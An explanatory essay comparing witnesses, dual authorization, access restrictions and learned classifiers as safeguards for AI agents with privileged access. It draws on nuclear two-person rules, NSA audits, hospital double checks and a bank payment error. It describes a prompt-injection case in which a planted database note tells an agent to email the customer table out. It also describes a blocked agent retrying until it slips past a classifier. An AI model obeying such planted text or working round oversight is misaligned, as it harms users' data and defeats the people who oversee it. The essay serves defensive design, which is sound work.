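# Witnesses and access restrictions as safeguards for AI agents with privileged access

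## Privileged agents and the safeguards compared here

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Companies use agents to write and release software, sort through security alerts and reconcile accounts. Some of that work needs privileged access, which is permission to do things ordinary users cannot, such as deleting a live database that customers depend on or changing other accounts' rights. An agent with that permission can, in seconds, do as much harm as a careless or dishonest administrator.

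Organizations have long relied on two main methods to control dangerous powers. They have a second person watch or approve what the person using the power does, or they don't give anyone the power in the first place. Missile crews, hospitals and banks have decades of experience with these methods, including their failures. Neither method needs a trained model that can tell good behaviour from bad. The newer alternative, the learned classifier, is a trained model that judges whether to allow an agent's proposed action.

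### From a request to a deleted row

A retailer might ask an agent to clear old records from its customer database. A language model can only produce text, so other software, called the harness, has to do the deleting. The harness sends the model the retailer's request, along with a list of tools and the inputs each tool accepts. The model returns a structured request that names one tool and its arguments, such as a query that counts the customers who have ordered nothing for seven years. The harness runs the query with a credential, a password or token that the database accepts as proof of certain rights, and sends the result (say, 40,000 customers) back to the model. The model then requests a deletion, and the loop repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of another request. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the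 same loop and adds that the model "never runs anything on its own".

A safeguard can therefore act between the model's request and its execution, but the retailer does not always control that step. Anthropic's own servers run a few tools, such as web search, and the retailer's software usually sees those calls only after they have finished. A retailer that wants a person to approve each of those calls beforehand cannot put the check in its own harness.

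The database checks only the credential. It has no record of what the retailer asked for and cannot distinguish a sensible deletion from a foolish one, so the credential limits the damage the agent can do, whatever its instructions. An agent with a read-only credential cannot finish the job, and the worst it can do is leak customer data. An administrator's credential lets it finish the job, but also lets it drop the whole database, create new accounts and delete the backups if the credential gives access to them.

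A model can cause this kind of harm without being malicious. It may take "old" to refer to the date a customer joined, and delete the records of the retailer's most loyal customers. It may be connected to the live database when the retailer meant it to use a test copy. Or a customer may have written a note in their own record telling any reader to email the full table to an outside address. An agent that obeys the note has fallen for prompt injection, which is text in the material an agent reads that it wrongly follows as an instruction.

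Telling the agent to be careful gives only limited protection. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design proposal from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock notes that teams commonly write "do not access production" into a prompt, and objects that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary". Cloudflare sells the kind of network controls Silverlock recommends, which is a reason for some skepticism, but the argument doesn't depend on the product, because the attacker's text reaches the model through the same channel as the retailer's instruction.

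Government agencies share the worry. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a national cyber security agency, and its foreign partners list privilege first among the five groups of risk in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In announcing the document, ASD (2026) advised organizations to introduce agents in stages and keep them to low-risk tasks.

### Watching, approving and withholding

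A witness is a second party who must observe or check an action and can stop it. The strictest form is the two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to be present throughout, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. *Two-person control*, a glossary entry from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the official US definition, which requires "continuous surveillance and control" by people who are each "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures". A guard who watches the screen all day but cannot read database commands does not meet that last requirement. A line-of-sight rule is less strict, because it requires the person or process under supervision to stay in the witness's continuous view but does not require the witness to understand what is happening.

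A witness acts while the agent is carrying out a task. A person enforces this safeguard, usually by following a policy document, although hardware can help, as with the two keys of a missile crew. At the retailer, a colleague might follow the agent's commands on a shared screen, ready to end the session. A witness who can only interrupt is some use against slow, many-step harm but very little against a single command, because a deletion that takes half a second is over before anyone can read it. To stop such a command, the retailer has to make the software wait for the witness, which makes the witness an approver.

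Under dual authorization, software or a physical lock blocks an action until two authorized parties have approved it. The two need not be present together. In the retailer's case, the harness would hold the deletion until the employee who set the task and a second administrator had both seen the command, including its count of 40,000, and approved it.

Dual authorization works only if the command that runs is the one that passed the check. Silverlock's design therefore freezes the complete request before the decision and executes that frozen copy afterwards. There must also be no way to carry out the deletion without the approvals. If the requirement exists only in a staff handbook and the agent's credential works without the approvals, the retailer has a dual authorization policy but no mechanism to enforce it.

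A second approval is most useful when it is independent, meaning the second reviewer does not know the first reviewer's answer or share the first reviewer's sources of error. Suppose two reviewers each miss one bad deletion in ten. If their errors are unrelated, only one bad deletion in a hundred gets past both. If both rely on the same misleading summary from the agent, they may miss the same deletions, and the second review then adds only delay.

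The other old method is to withhold access. Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its current task needs. An agent with no right to delete backups cannot delete them, however it reasons and whatever it has read. Software enforces most of these restrictions. A database may reject the command, or the agent may run inside a sandbox, where the operating system or network blocks a program from reaching anything outside set limits. Access can also be restricted physically, by keeping a computer in a locked room with no network connection.

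For the retailer, a restriction might be modeled on Silverlock's task grants, which name the permitted operations and tables and set a time limit (ten minutes in one example). The credential would let the agent delete only those rows of the customer table with no order in seven years, and it would expire with the task. The model never receives the key that makes the credential usable. Silverlock's design also closes outside connections before it releases protected data to the model, so an agent that followed the planted note could not email the table. The agent can still do harm within the grant. If the seven-year condition is written incorrectly, the database will delete the wrong rows, and Silverlock acknowledges that data can still leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls.

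Somebody also has to know in advance what the task needs. They can learn this for a payroll program by reading the code, but it may not be possible for an agent. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to set least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the work as soliciting comments (SI, for "Super Intelligence", is NIST's current term for AI).

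Tight restrictions also cause difficulty when something breaks at night and the one person on duty lacks the rights to fix it. Break-glass access makes the restriction tolerable by providing an emergency route past it, which the organization logs and reviews afterwards. This route also weakens the restriction, because an agent that can open it has privileged access, and the review comes too late to prevent damage such as the loss of a database.

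The ideas are half a century old. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), gave least privilege as one of eight design principles, chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error, and likened it to the military's need-to-know rule. Dual authorization descends from another of the eight, separation of privilege, which requires two keys held by different people, so that no single deception or breach of trust can open the lock. They credited R. Needham with making this observation in 1973. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson built a related commercial practice, separation of duty, into a model of computer security. It requires different people to carry out the different steps of a sensitive transaction, so a clerk may prepare vouchers and issue cheques, but may not issue the cheque for a voucher they prepared. By that standard, an agent that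 writes a deletion script should not also certify it. Their paper drew enough attention to prompt a workshop that October, which NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principles, that access decisions should be based on permission rather than exclusion, also applies to classifiers. If a needed action is missing from a list of permitted ones, the mistake is noticed quickly because somebody's work stops, whereas a dangerous action missing from a list of forbidden ones goes through, perhaps without anyone noticing. A classifier that allows whatever does not look harmful has the same weakness as a list of forbidden actions, even though no one wrote such a list.

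### Misses, false alarms and rare harm

A learned classifier, like an approver, checks an action before it runs. If the harness blocks whatever the classifier rejects, enforcement is as firm as under dual authorization. But the classifier can be wrong in two ways, each measured by its own rate. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that a check lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. When harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by thousands to one, most alarms can be false even if both rates are low.

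Suppose, using invented figures, that the retailer's agents propose 100,000 actions a month, and the classifier misses 10% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. What the retailer sees depends on how many of the proposed actions are harmful.

| Harmful actions per 100,000 | Caught | Let through | Harmless actions blocked | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 990 | 48% |
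| 100 | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Writing h for the share of actions that are harmful, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

and as h shrinks, the harmless actions come to dominate the bottom of the fraction. In the last row the retailer gets about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real. At five minutes an alarm, that is 84 hours of somebody's month to find nine bad actions, while the tenth has gone through without any alarm. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be far better, with about one alarm in twelve real. But the usual way to get there with a given classifier is to demand stronger evidence before it raises an alarm, and then it misses more.

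The same arithmetic applies to human approval. If a person at the retailer has to approve every action, with no classifier, then in the last row only one request in 10,000 is harmful, and reviewing the rest wastes the person's time. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. Silverlock compares the stream of prompts to Windows User Account Control, which asked for so many confirmations that people stopped reading them. Silverlock gives no measured rates, but human approvers also miss some harmful requests, and they are likely to miss a larger share as they see more harmless ones.

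A blocked agent may try the same thing another way, which widens the difference between classifiers and restrictions. If each of ten attempts had an independent 10% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that catches one version will probably catch near copies, which lowers the figure, while an agent that learns from each refusal could raise it. By contrast, an agent that lacks permission to delete the backups will fail however many times it tries, unless it finds another credential or a flaw in the enforcement.

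Restrictions also raise false alarms. Silverlock admits that a broad policy will deny harmless activity as well as harmful activity. But these denials recur in the same place, so an administrator can find the rule responsible and correct it for later tasks.

### What to ask of each safeguard

Organizations rarely have to choose only one safeguard. In July, ASD (2026) recommended combining minimum permissions for agents, human approval for high-impact actions and continuous monitoring of what agents do. That still leaves open how much protection each safeguard provides, and comparing a missile crew with a hospital ward or a coding agent requires asking the same questions about each.

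Safeguards differ in what they assume, who or what enforces them, and how they fail. Dual authorization assumes an approver who understands the command and is not colluding with the person requesting it. A sandbox assumes that its boundaries have no gaps and that its owner set them in the right place. Enforcement matters because a tired employee can waive a handbook rule but not a database restriction. An inattentive witness fails silently, and the record may show a proper second signature on a disastrous command, whereas a permission that is too narrow draws a complaint from whoever needed it.

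These safeguards also take time and labour, and they can stop an agent from doing useful work. A second administrator who spends three minutes on each of 200 deletions a day has ten hours of work, more than a full-time job. A restriction takes little labour once it is in place, but an agent that cannot delete anything cannot clear the database, so somebody has to do the job by hand or widen the agent's credential. Silverlock warns that the people who write access policies may grant too much access to avoid support tickets. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their eight principles for a similar reason, since protection depends on people being willing to apply it "routinely and automatically".

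## The two-person rule in nuclear custody and at the NSA

The US Air Force applies the two-person concept to nuclear weapons, the systems that launch them, and critical components such as missile guidance sets and devices that hold launch codes. The Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) stated the aim as ensuring that a lone individual "cannot" do something wrong with a weapon, whether by mistake or on purpose. Its replacement, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), aims only to minimize and detect opportunities to do so. Events in 2013 suggest that this lower aim is more realistic.

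### Who counts as a second person

The two-person rule requires each member of the team to be certified by a personnel reliability programme, trained in nuclear safety and assigned to the task, so the presence of any two people is not enough. Each must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. If one starts an incorrect procedure, the other must stop it at once and report it. *The myth of the big red button*, an article by Wiese from the Air Force's 90th Missile Wing, describes the reliability programme's monitors, who check that everyone with access is mentally, physically and personally fit for the work.

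Two people with only interim certificates cannot form a team, and neither can a guard who controls the entrance to a zone and a technician working inside it. A visitor without the qualifications may enter to do a job only if a qualified team of two escorts them, so a job for one uncertified electrician requires three people. The escorts, too, must be able to tell when the electrician is doing something wrong.

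The teams work in no-lone zones, which are areas that nobody may occupy alone. NIST's *no-lone zone (NLZ)* gives the definition for national security systems, which requires two or more cleared people to "remain within sight of each other" but includes no test of their understanding.

The U.S. Air Force requires more knowledge than that but, in some situations, less observation. A team member may go briefly out of sight when constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible. In a group of three or more, one person may use a lavatory inside the zone if it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where that person is and why. A violation occurs when a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper, even if that person did nothing.

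### What the hardware enforces

When no team is present, a critical component can be kept in a vault with two padlocks on every entrance, as long as no one person can open both. A single lock that needs two separate combinations is also allowed. Motion and door detectors send signals to a remote station that is always staffed.

The best-known example is the launch switches in a Minuteman launch control centre, an underground capsule where two officers control ten nuclear missiles. According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the crew at the Delta One centre kept two launch keys in a locked red box. After authenticating an order, each officer put a key into a console, and they had to turn the keys in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. The launch also needed a second vote from another centre or an airborne command post. In another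 National Park Service account, a former missile officer recalls that at each change of shift the outgoing crew took its own locks off the red box and the officers inventoried the keys.

Regulation and physical construction both enforce the two-person rule, but construction enforces some of its conditions much better than others. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* also distinguishes between these two means of enforcement.

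| What the rule needs | What construction enforces | What depends on discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Two people act | Switches 12 feet apart, two locks on an entrance | Keeping keys and combinations separate |
| Both have authority | Locked entrances | Screening, assignment, identity checks |
| Both can detect a wrong act | Nothing | Training, honest testing, staying awake |
| Each can see the other | A shared room, at most | Staying in position, accounting for anyone out of sight |
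| One can stop the other | A launch vote needs both officers | Refusing, intervening, reporting |

The 12 feet between the switches prevent one officer from turning both keys, however tired or careless the officers are. But the distance does not ensure that either officer thinks about the order, and two officers can still turn their keys if they believe the same forged order or conspire. The Air Force guards against conspiracy partly by adding witnesses, through the second crew's vote, and partly by withholding access. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), no individual, courier team or installation team may have a combination of codes that reveals the information needed to launch. This applies least privilege to a whole team, so colleagues who agree to break the rules still lack something they need.

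The missile rules also give the witnesses time to intervene. At least two launch centres must monitor each missile and be able to block its launch. After a single launch command, a timer must run for at least 30 minutes so that crews elsewhere can recognize the command and block it. The wording implies that the command could take effect once the timer ran out. That seems to conflict with an officer's assurance to Wiese that one crew cannot launch by itself, though perhaps the officer meant that one crew cannot launch over another's objection.

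When only one centre can still monitor the missiles and block a launch, the Air Force restricts that centre's ability to launch them. Either crews lock the affected missiles' safety switches in the safe position, or the remaining centre operates with a control panel that carries only the inhibit code. Outside periods of heightened readiness, its crew must also clear the launch codes from the equipment. The crew can then stop a launch but cannot order one, and both officers must stay awake.

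### Blast doors left open

A launch shift lasts 24 hours, and one officer at a time may sleep, leaving only the other awake beside the launch controls. The Air Force accepts this as long as the capsule's blast door keeps everyone else out. Under the rule in force in 2013, both officers had to be awake and "capable of detecting an unauthorized act" if the door was open or anyone else was present, according to the Associated Press report in CBS News' *4 Air Force officers punished for breaking nukes rules*.

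In April 2013, at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, an officer opened the door to take in a food delivery while the other officer napped. The Air Force found the officer who opened it "derelict in his duties", Starr (2013) reported for CNN in *Missile doors left open while Air Force nuclear officer slept*. In May, at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, an officer left the door open for a maintenance team while the other slept, according to an AFP report in Space War. The Air Force punished all four officers. The Malmstrom commander forfeited $3,045 in pay for two months and faced a board that could discharge him.

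Each capsule had two authorized people in it, and the launch switches were the usual distance apart. But the rule also requires each person to be able to detect a wrong act, which a sleeping officer cannot do. An officer may sleep only when the door is closed, and in both cases it was open. At Malmstrom a maintenance worker was also in the capsule, which alone required both officers to be awake.

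The duty to report failed at Malmstrom as well, and superiors learned of the violation from the maintenance worker. The crew's deputy commander, who had been asleep, at first denied the violation, then confessed and said her commander had encouraged her to lie. Two people who share a long shift and both expect punishment if a violation is discovered have good reasons to cover for each other, so their errors are far from independent.

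The miss rate is unknown because nobody knows how many violations there were. An Air Force spokesman told the AP that these cases were the only disciplinary ones over blast doors in at least two years. But one of the Minot officers admitted to doing the same thing "a few" times before without getting caught, and other officials said that more violations had gone undetected. Lieutenant General James Kowalski, who commanded the missile force, called it a problem of discipline, not training.

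The Air Force said that other safeguards had kept the missiles secure. An intruder would have had to get past armed patrols and a guarded elevator to reach the door, so the danger from any one nap was probably small. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who wanted to phase the missiles out, was more worried about the codes inside. He said that if an outsider might have seen them, the military could have to invalidate them and might be unable to use any of the arsenal until it issued new codes. Both could be right. According to the AP, the officers took the risk for a meal because the fear of a Soviet attack had faded and they no longer strictly obeyed the door rule.

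Checking that an officer can detect a wrong act is harder than seeing that a door is open, and the Air Force relies on training and tests to do it. The Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps* reports that in 2013 an investigation into drug dealing uncovered widespread cheating on missile officers' proficiency tests at Malmstrom. An officer who cheats may still know the job, but the test result no longer shows that.

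The rule also takes a lot of people. The 2013 force had 450 missiles, with ten to a centre and two officers on duty in each, so it needed 45 centres and 90 officers on duty at all times, even though none of them expected to launch a missile.

### The NSA after Snowden

After Edward Snowden's disclosures, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects US signals intelligence, tried to apply the two-person rule to computing. Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to Pentagon auditors. System administrators need broad access to keep computers running, so the agency could not just withdraw it. Instead, its director, General Keith Alexander, introduced a two-person system for them. According to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018), the general idea was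 that nobody could reach sensitive information without another employee's approval. This system is closer to dual authorization than to the missile crews' rule.

Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms became one of 40 measures the NSA called Secure-the-Net initiatives. The director wanted them all finished by June 2015, and that month the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had finished 34. Congress asked for a check, which led to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). A redacted version came out in June 2017 after a freedom of information request (Government Executive, 2017).

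The auditors examined the seven privileged-access initiatives they considered most important and visited four sites: the agency's headquarters, its Texas centre, the Utah Data Center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. They did not choose the sites at random, so their findings cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole agency. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that four initiatives were implemented or partially implemented. Only two of those were fully effective: a new model for administering systems and a count of the administrators. Two-person access was only partially implemented.

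Staff followed consistent procedures for authorizing entry to the rooms, but the Department of Defense Inspector General found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment at every site visited except headquarters. The agency also had no guidance on managing keys. When racks are unlocked, two people can reach anything in the room instead of only the machines they came to service, and one could misuse that access while the other is briefly distracted. Without rules on who holds which key, nobody can be sure that opening a lock requires two people.

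The measure also did not cover administrators who logged in from a desk elsewhere, because they never passed through the machine-room door. Monitoring their commands fell under a separate initiative to oversee privileged users with technology, which the auditors found the NSA had not fully implemented.

The NSA's attempts to limit access also failed. Before the leak, the agency did not know how many privileged users it had. In the summer of 2013 it removed privileges from a group of them and made them reapply, and it later used the resulting count to report a reduction. The number of privileged users then rose steadily until the audit, as did the number of data transfer agents, who may move data on removable media. Motherboard considered the failure to limit access a more fundamental problem than the unlocked racks, which seems right because every additional privileged user is another person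 to watch.

The NSA agreed with all the recommendations, though the auditors judged some of its responses incomplete. It called its progress since the leaks "a good news story" and argued that no single measure could eliminate the insider threat. It also argued that the situation in 2013 had been urgent and asked the auditors to soften a sentence saying it had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks, but they declined.

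Urgency reasonably excuses the NSA's hasty start, but it does not explain why the problems continued. In 2018 the agency's own inspector general found that it had still not properly implemented two-person access at its data centres and equipment rooms, as Nextgov reported. Defense One (2019) reported the same shortcoming, and Christopher Burgess, who spent nearly three decades at the CIA, listed it again in his summary of an inspector general's report from around 2021. The agency's reply to the 2016 audit, which noted that its mission requirements shift daily, may offer a better explanation. A missile crew repeats a small set of written procedures in one room, whereas administrators do many different jobs on many machines, and the second person has to keep up with all of them.

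### An agent as one of the two

AI laboratories also face insider threats, and a draft security standard for them includes two-person rules. An AI agent with privileged access raises a different problem, because the agent would be one of the two parties. It is more like the NSA administrator than the missile officer, since it works through a credential and never has to open a door or a server rack.

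Authority is the easiest condition to meet formally, because an organization can give the agent an identity and assign it a task. When the Air Force certifies an officer, it expects the officer to behave much the same way the next week, but an agent that passed every test in the morning may read a planted instruction in the afternoon and start following it. Certification offers little protection against that, so the organization has to rely more on the witness.

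A live display of the agent's commands would meet the letter of a line-of-sight rule, but a person watching it could still miss most of what the agent did. If the agent ran a command every half-second, it would run 7,200 in an hour, and someone who needed ten seconds to read each one would take 20 hours to read them all.

The reasoning behind the Air Force's lavatory exception also applies to AI agents. Nobody has to watch a person who cannot reach anything dangerous. Similarly, there is no need to read the commands that an agent runs on a disposable, offline copy of a database. The watcher can focus on the agent's requests to access the live database.

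For that moment, the retailer's harness could copy the missile timer and hold each deletion for 30 minutes, during which a watcher could cancel it. Unlike dual authorization, a timer lets the deletion go ahead if the watcher does nothing, so it gives no protection if the watcher is asleep. Forty deletions, each depending on the one before, would also take 20 hours. But some delay is necessary, because a watcher cannot stop a command that finishes in milliseconds.

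The treatment of a lone launch centre would also carry over to AI agents. If the watcher's display lost its connection, or the watcher stopped responding, the harness could replace the agent's credential with a read-only one.

A person can detect some wrong acts, but not all, without understanding them. The maintenance worker at Malmstrom did not need to know about launch codes to see that an officer was asleep and a door was open. Missile crews inspect numbered seals on their launch equipment at every shift change, and anyone can recognize a broken seal as a warning without knowing what the intruder did. Similarly, an untrained watcher could notice that an agent was about to delete 400,000 customer records when the work order specified 40,000, or was sending a file to an address not on the approved list.

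Software can also make those comparisons, without tiring, and a database permission or network rule can enforce the result. A person is still needed to catch commands that look normal but are wrong, such as a deletion that uses the wrong date but returns a believable number of customers. To catch that mistake, the watcher has to be able to read the query and know what the retailer wanted. The Air Force requires that level of understanding even from escorts, a standard that Microsoft's remote "digital escorts" tested in cloud computing. A watcher who meets it is usually an engineer who could have written the query, and the retailer was using an agent partly to save engineers' time.

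## Second checks in hospitals and in a bank payment

Hospitals often meet that standard, because the nurse who checks a medicine is usually qualified to give it. One nurse prepares the dose, and a second confirms the drug, the amount and the patient before the first gives it. Researchers have watched thousands of these checks and counted the errors that got through, so hospitals offer measured results, which missile crews and the NSA do not.

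### Checking without knowing the answer

Suppose a doctor orders 5 mg of a drug for a child, and the drug comes as a liquid with 10 mg in each millilitre. The right volume is 0.5 ml, but the first nurse misplaces the decimal point and draws up 5 ml. The nurse shows a colleague the syringe and says, "Five milligrams, so that's 5 ml." The colleague sees 5 ml in the syringe and agrees. Researchers call this a primed check, because the checker has heard the answer before working it out.

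In an independent check, the colleague reads the doctor's order, works out the volume alone, gets 0.5 ml, and only then looks at the syringe, so the mistake is obvious. Both checks involve two qualified people and produce the same two signatures.

Independent checks can miss errors even when the nurses follow the procedure. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, distinguish errors that arise in one person's thinking from errors with an outside cause, such as illegible handwriting. A second nurse is unlikely to repeat the first nurse's arithmetic mistake. Koyama and colleagues expect independent checks to help with outside causes too, since neither nurse passes a misreading to the other, but two nurses can still misread the same handwriting in the same way.

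### Mandated checks in a children's hospital

Between April and September 2016, seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications followed nurses on nine wards of a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney. They recorded how 298 nurses gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children, and what the second nurse did when there was one. The observers did not see the children's charts. A reviewer later compared their records with the charts to find the errors, without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked.

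The hospital required an independent check for most medicines. Its policy explained the procedure step by step, included a flow chart, and instructed nurses not to tell each other the details beforehand. The policy applied to 3,563 of the doses.

| What the second nurse did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked every observed step independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| Checked after hearing at least one detail | 3,296 | 92.5% |
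| Checked incompletely or not at all | 231 | 6.5% |

Nurses almost always found a colleague to do the check, but they also almost always revealed the answer to that colleague beforehand. An auditor who only counted signatures would have found excellent compliance. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, also warns that, in general, a documented check is not necessarily independent or attentive.

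The checks made little visible difference. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except errors in timing, and one dose could have several. After they adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error with a double check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21).

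That interval is consistent with a worthwhile benefit and also with some harm. Only 231 doses went without a full check, which is a small comparison group, and 36 independent checks are far too few to show whether independent checking works. The researchers tested the checks that nurses actually performed, which fell short of what the policy asked for.

Checks were associated with fewer errors when nurses chose to ask for them. The policy made checks optional for 1,577 doses of lower-risk medicines, such as vitamins and skin creams, and nurses requested them for 416 of those doses. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, and the adjusted odds of an error were 0.71 times as high with a check (0.54 to 0.95). Only seven of the requested checks were independent, so independence cannot explain the difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often,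 perhaps because they had a specific doubt, which would have told the colleague where to look. But nurses also asked more often when they were not multitasking, so they may have made fewer errors because they had more time to be careful. These explanations are hard to separate because the checks were not randomly assigned.

The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, so the researchers estimated that mandated checks took 133 hours of nursing time a day and cost about A$2.7 million a year. They timed only 803 checks and offered these totals as a rough guide.

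### Evidence from other hospitals

The evidence from elsewhere is thin. Koyama and colleagues searched five databases for studies published up to October 2018 and found 13 that measured the effect of double checks or how often nurses did them. They rated only three as good. One of these, a Finnish study of 1,058 doses, found that the odds of an error with a double check were 0.44 times the odds without one. Another found no statistically significant effect on its main measure, and the third reported only whether nurses followed the procedure. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

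The good-quality study without a clear effect was a simulation in which researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug and watched whether 43 pairs of nurses noticed. In the double-check group, 33% of pairs caught the wrong dose and all caught the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% in the single-check group. With so few pairs, the true effect could be anything from negligible to very large. The two groups also handled different drugs, insulin and midazolam, and nurses may be warier of insulin whatever the policy requires. Still, pairs who checked independently caught both errors more often than pairs who primed each other, as the theory predicts.

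A much larger trial, published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on geriatric wards. Double checks reduced recorded errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses, or about one fewer error for every 1,160 doses. The second nurse's work took 17 hours per 1,000 doses, according to a time-and-motion estimate from a geriatric ward. That implies about 20 hours of nursing time for each recorded error avoided. The actual time per error avoided was probably lower, because the trial relied partly on voluntary reports and would have missed many errors in both groups.

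In a British children's hospital, observers watched 2,000 doses and found that nurses double-checked 11 of the 15 steps in giving a dose at least 90% of the time. They double-checked the dose calculation least often, only 30% of the time. A second nurse can reread a label quickly but has to redo a calculation to check it.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organization that advises hospitals on preventing medication errors, replied to the review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*. It accepts that good studies are scarce but still supports judicious use of double checks. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) cites studies of community pharmacies in which double checks found errors in 2.6% to 4.2% of cases, with about half of the errors potentially significant. But these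 figures don't show how many errors the checks missed, and a first checker working alone might have been more careful.

Emergencies leave less time for careful checking. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the mistake but did not recognize it.

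### A trial of independent checking

The Sydney researchers could not test independent checks because nurses hardly ever performed them. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomized simulation published in March 2026, avoided this problem by assigning the type of check. In the simulation, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour sessions in which researchers had planted errors among the medicines. Each pair did both single and independent double checking, in random order.

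Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors when checking alone and 77.7% with independent double checks, which took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. If a single check misses 33.7% of errors and two checks fail independently, both should miss about 11% (0.337 × 0.337). The pairs missed 22.3%, nearly twice as many, so their errors were not independent even though they followed a procedure for independent checking.

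Nurses with at least five years' experience went from catching 63.2% of errors to 82.5%, while those with less experience went from 73.0% to 67.0%, a drop small enough to be chance. The researchers found evidence of social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task they share. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

This matters when two people review an AI agent's work. The retailer's employee who set the deletion task may read the agent's query less closely once a second administrator has to approve it. If the second administrator assumes that the employee has already read it closely, the two reviews together may be less thorough than one careful review.

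### Three approvals for $900 million

Banks use a form of dual authorization called maker-checker approval. One employee, the maker, enters a payment, and another, the checker, reviews it before the software releases the money. Citibank's procedure for loan payments, which the bank called six-eye review, added a third, more senior approver.

In August 2020 Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On August 11 it intended to send them $7.8 million in interest but sent more than $900 million, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *No $500M Windfall for Lenders in Mistaken Wire Transfer Case* (2022). About $894 million of that was the entire remaining principal, which Revlon did not have to repay until 2023, and the money came from Citibank's own funds.

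The trouble began with a workaround in Flexcube, the bank's loan software. Revlon was also rearranging part of the loan that day, and the easiest way to handle this was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying everything. The staff then had to divert the principal to an internal Citibank account so that only the interest would leave the bank.

Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, a law firm's commentary, reproduces the screen from the court's decision. The maker had selected the line labelled "PRINCIPAL", entered the internal account, and set the software to override its usual payment instructions. Anyone reading that screen would reasonably conclude that the principal would stay in the bank. But the software also required the internal account on two other lines, labelled "FRONT" and "FUND". The maker had not changed those, so the software wired the principal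 to the lenders.

The trial judge, Jesse Furman, described the approvals in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021). The maker and the checker worked for a contractor, and the approver was a Citibank manager. They all believed that filling in the principal line was enough, although the bank's manual required all three lines. The approver reviewed the entry and replied that it looked good and that the principal was going to the internal account.

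Flexcube displayed one more warning, that money was about to leave the bank, and asked whether to continue. The warning did not include the amount. The staff would have expected the same warning for a correct payment, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank, so it gave them no reason to stop. The maker noticed the error the next day during a routine review of completed transactions, after the lenders had received the money.

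### Why the third approver added nothing

Three people examined the transaction, none of them conspired, and the software would not have released the money without them. But each checked only whether the principal line contained the internal account, which it did. A fourth person who saw the same screen and shared their belief that this was enough would have approved it too.

A little algebra shows how quickly extra reviewers stop helping. Let c be the share of errors that mislead every reviewer in the same way, and m the chance that any one reviewer misses an error of another kind. Then n reviewers together miss

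c + (1 − c)mⁿ

of all errors. Adding reviewers shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves c where it was. The results of the 2026 nursing trial fit this formula if about 20% of the planted errors fooled everyone and each nurse missed about 17% of the rest. One nurse would then miss 33.7%, two would miss 22.3%, and three would miss 20.3%. The third nurse would take as long as the second and catch only two more errors in every hundred. This is a crude reading of the trial, since some of the shortfall came from loafing, which a third person might well make worse.

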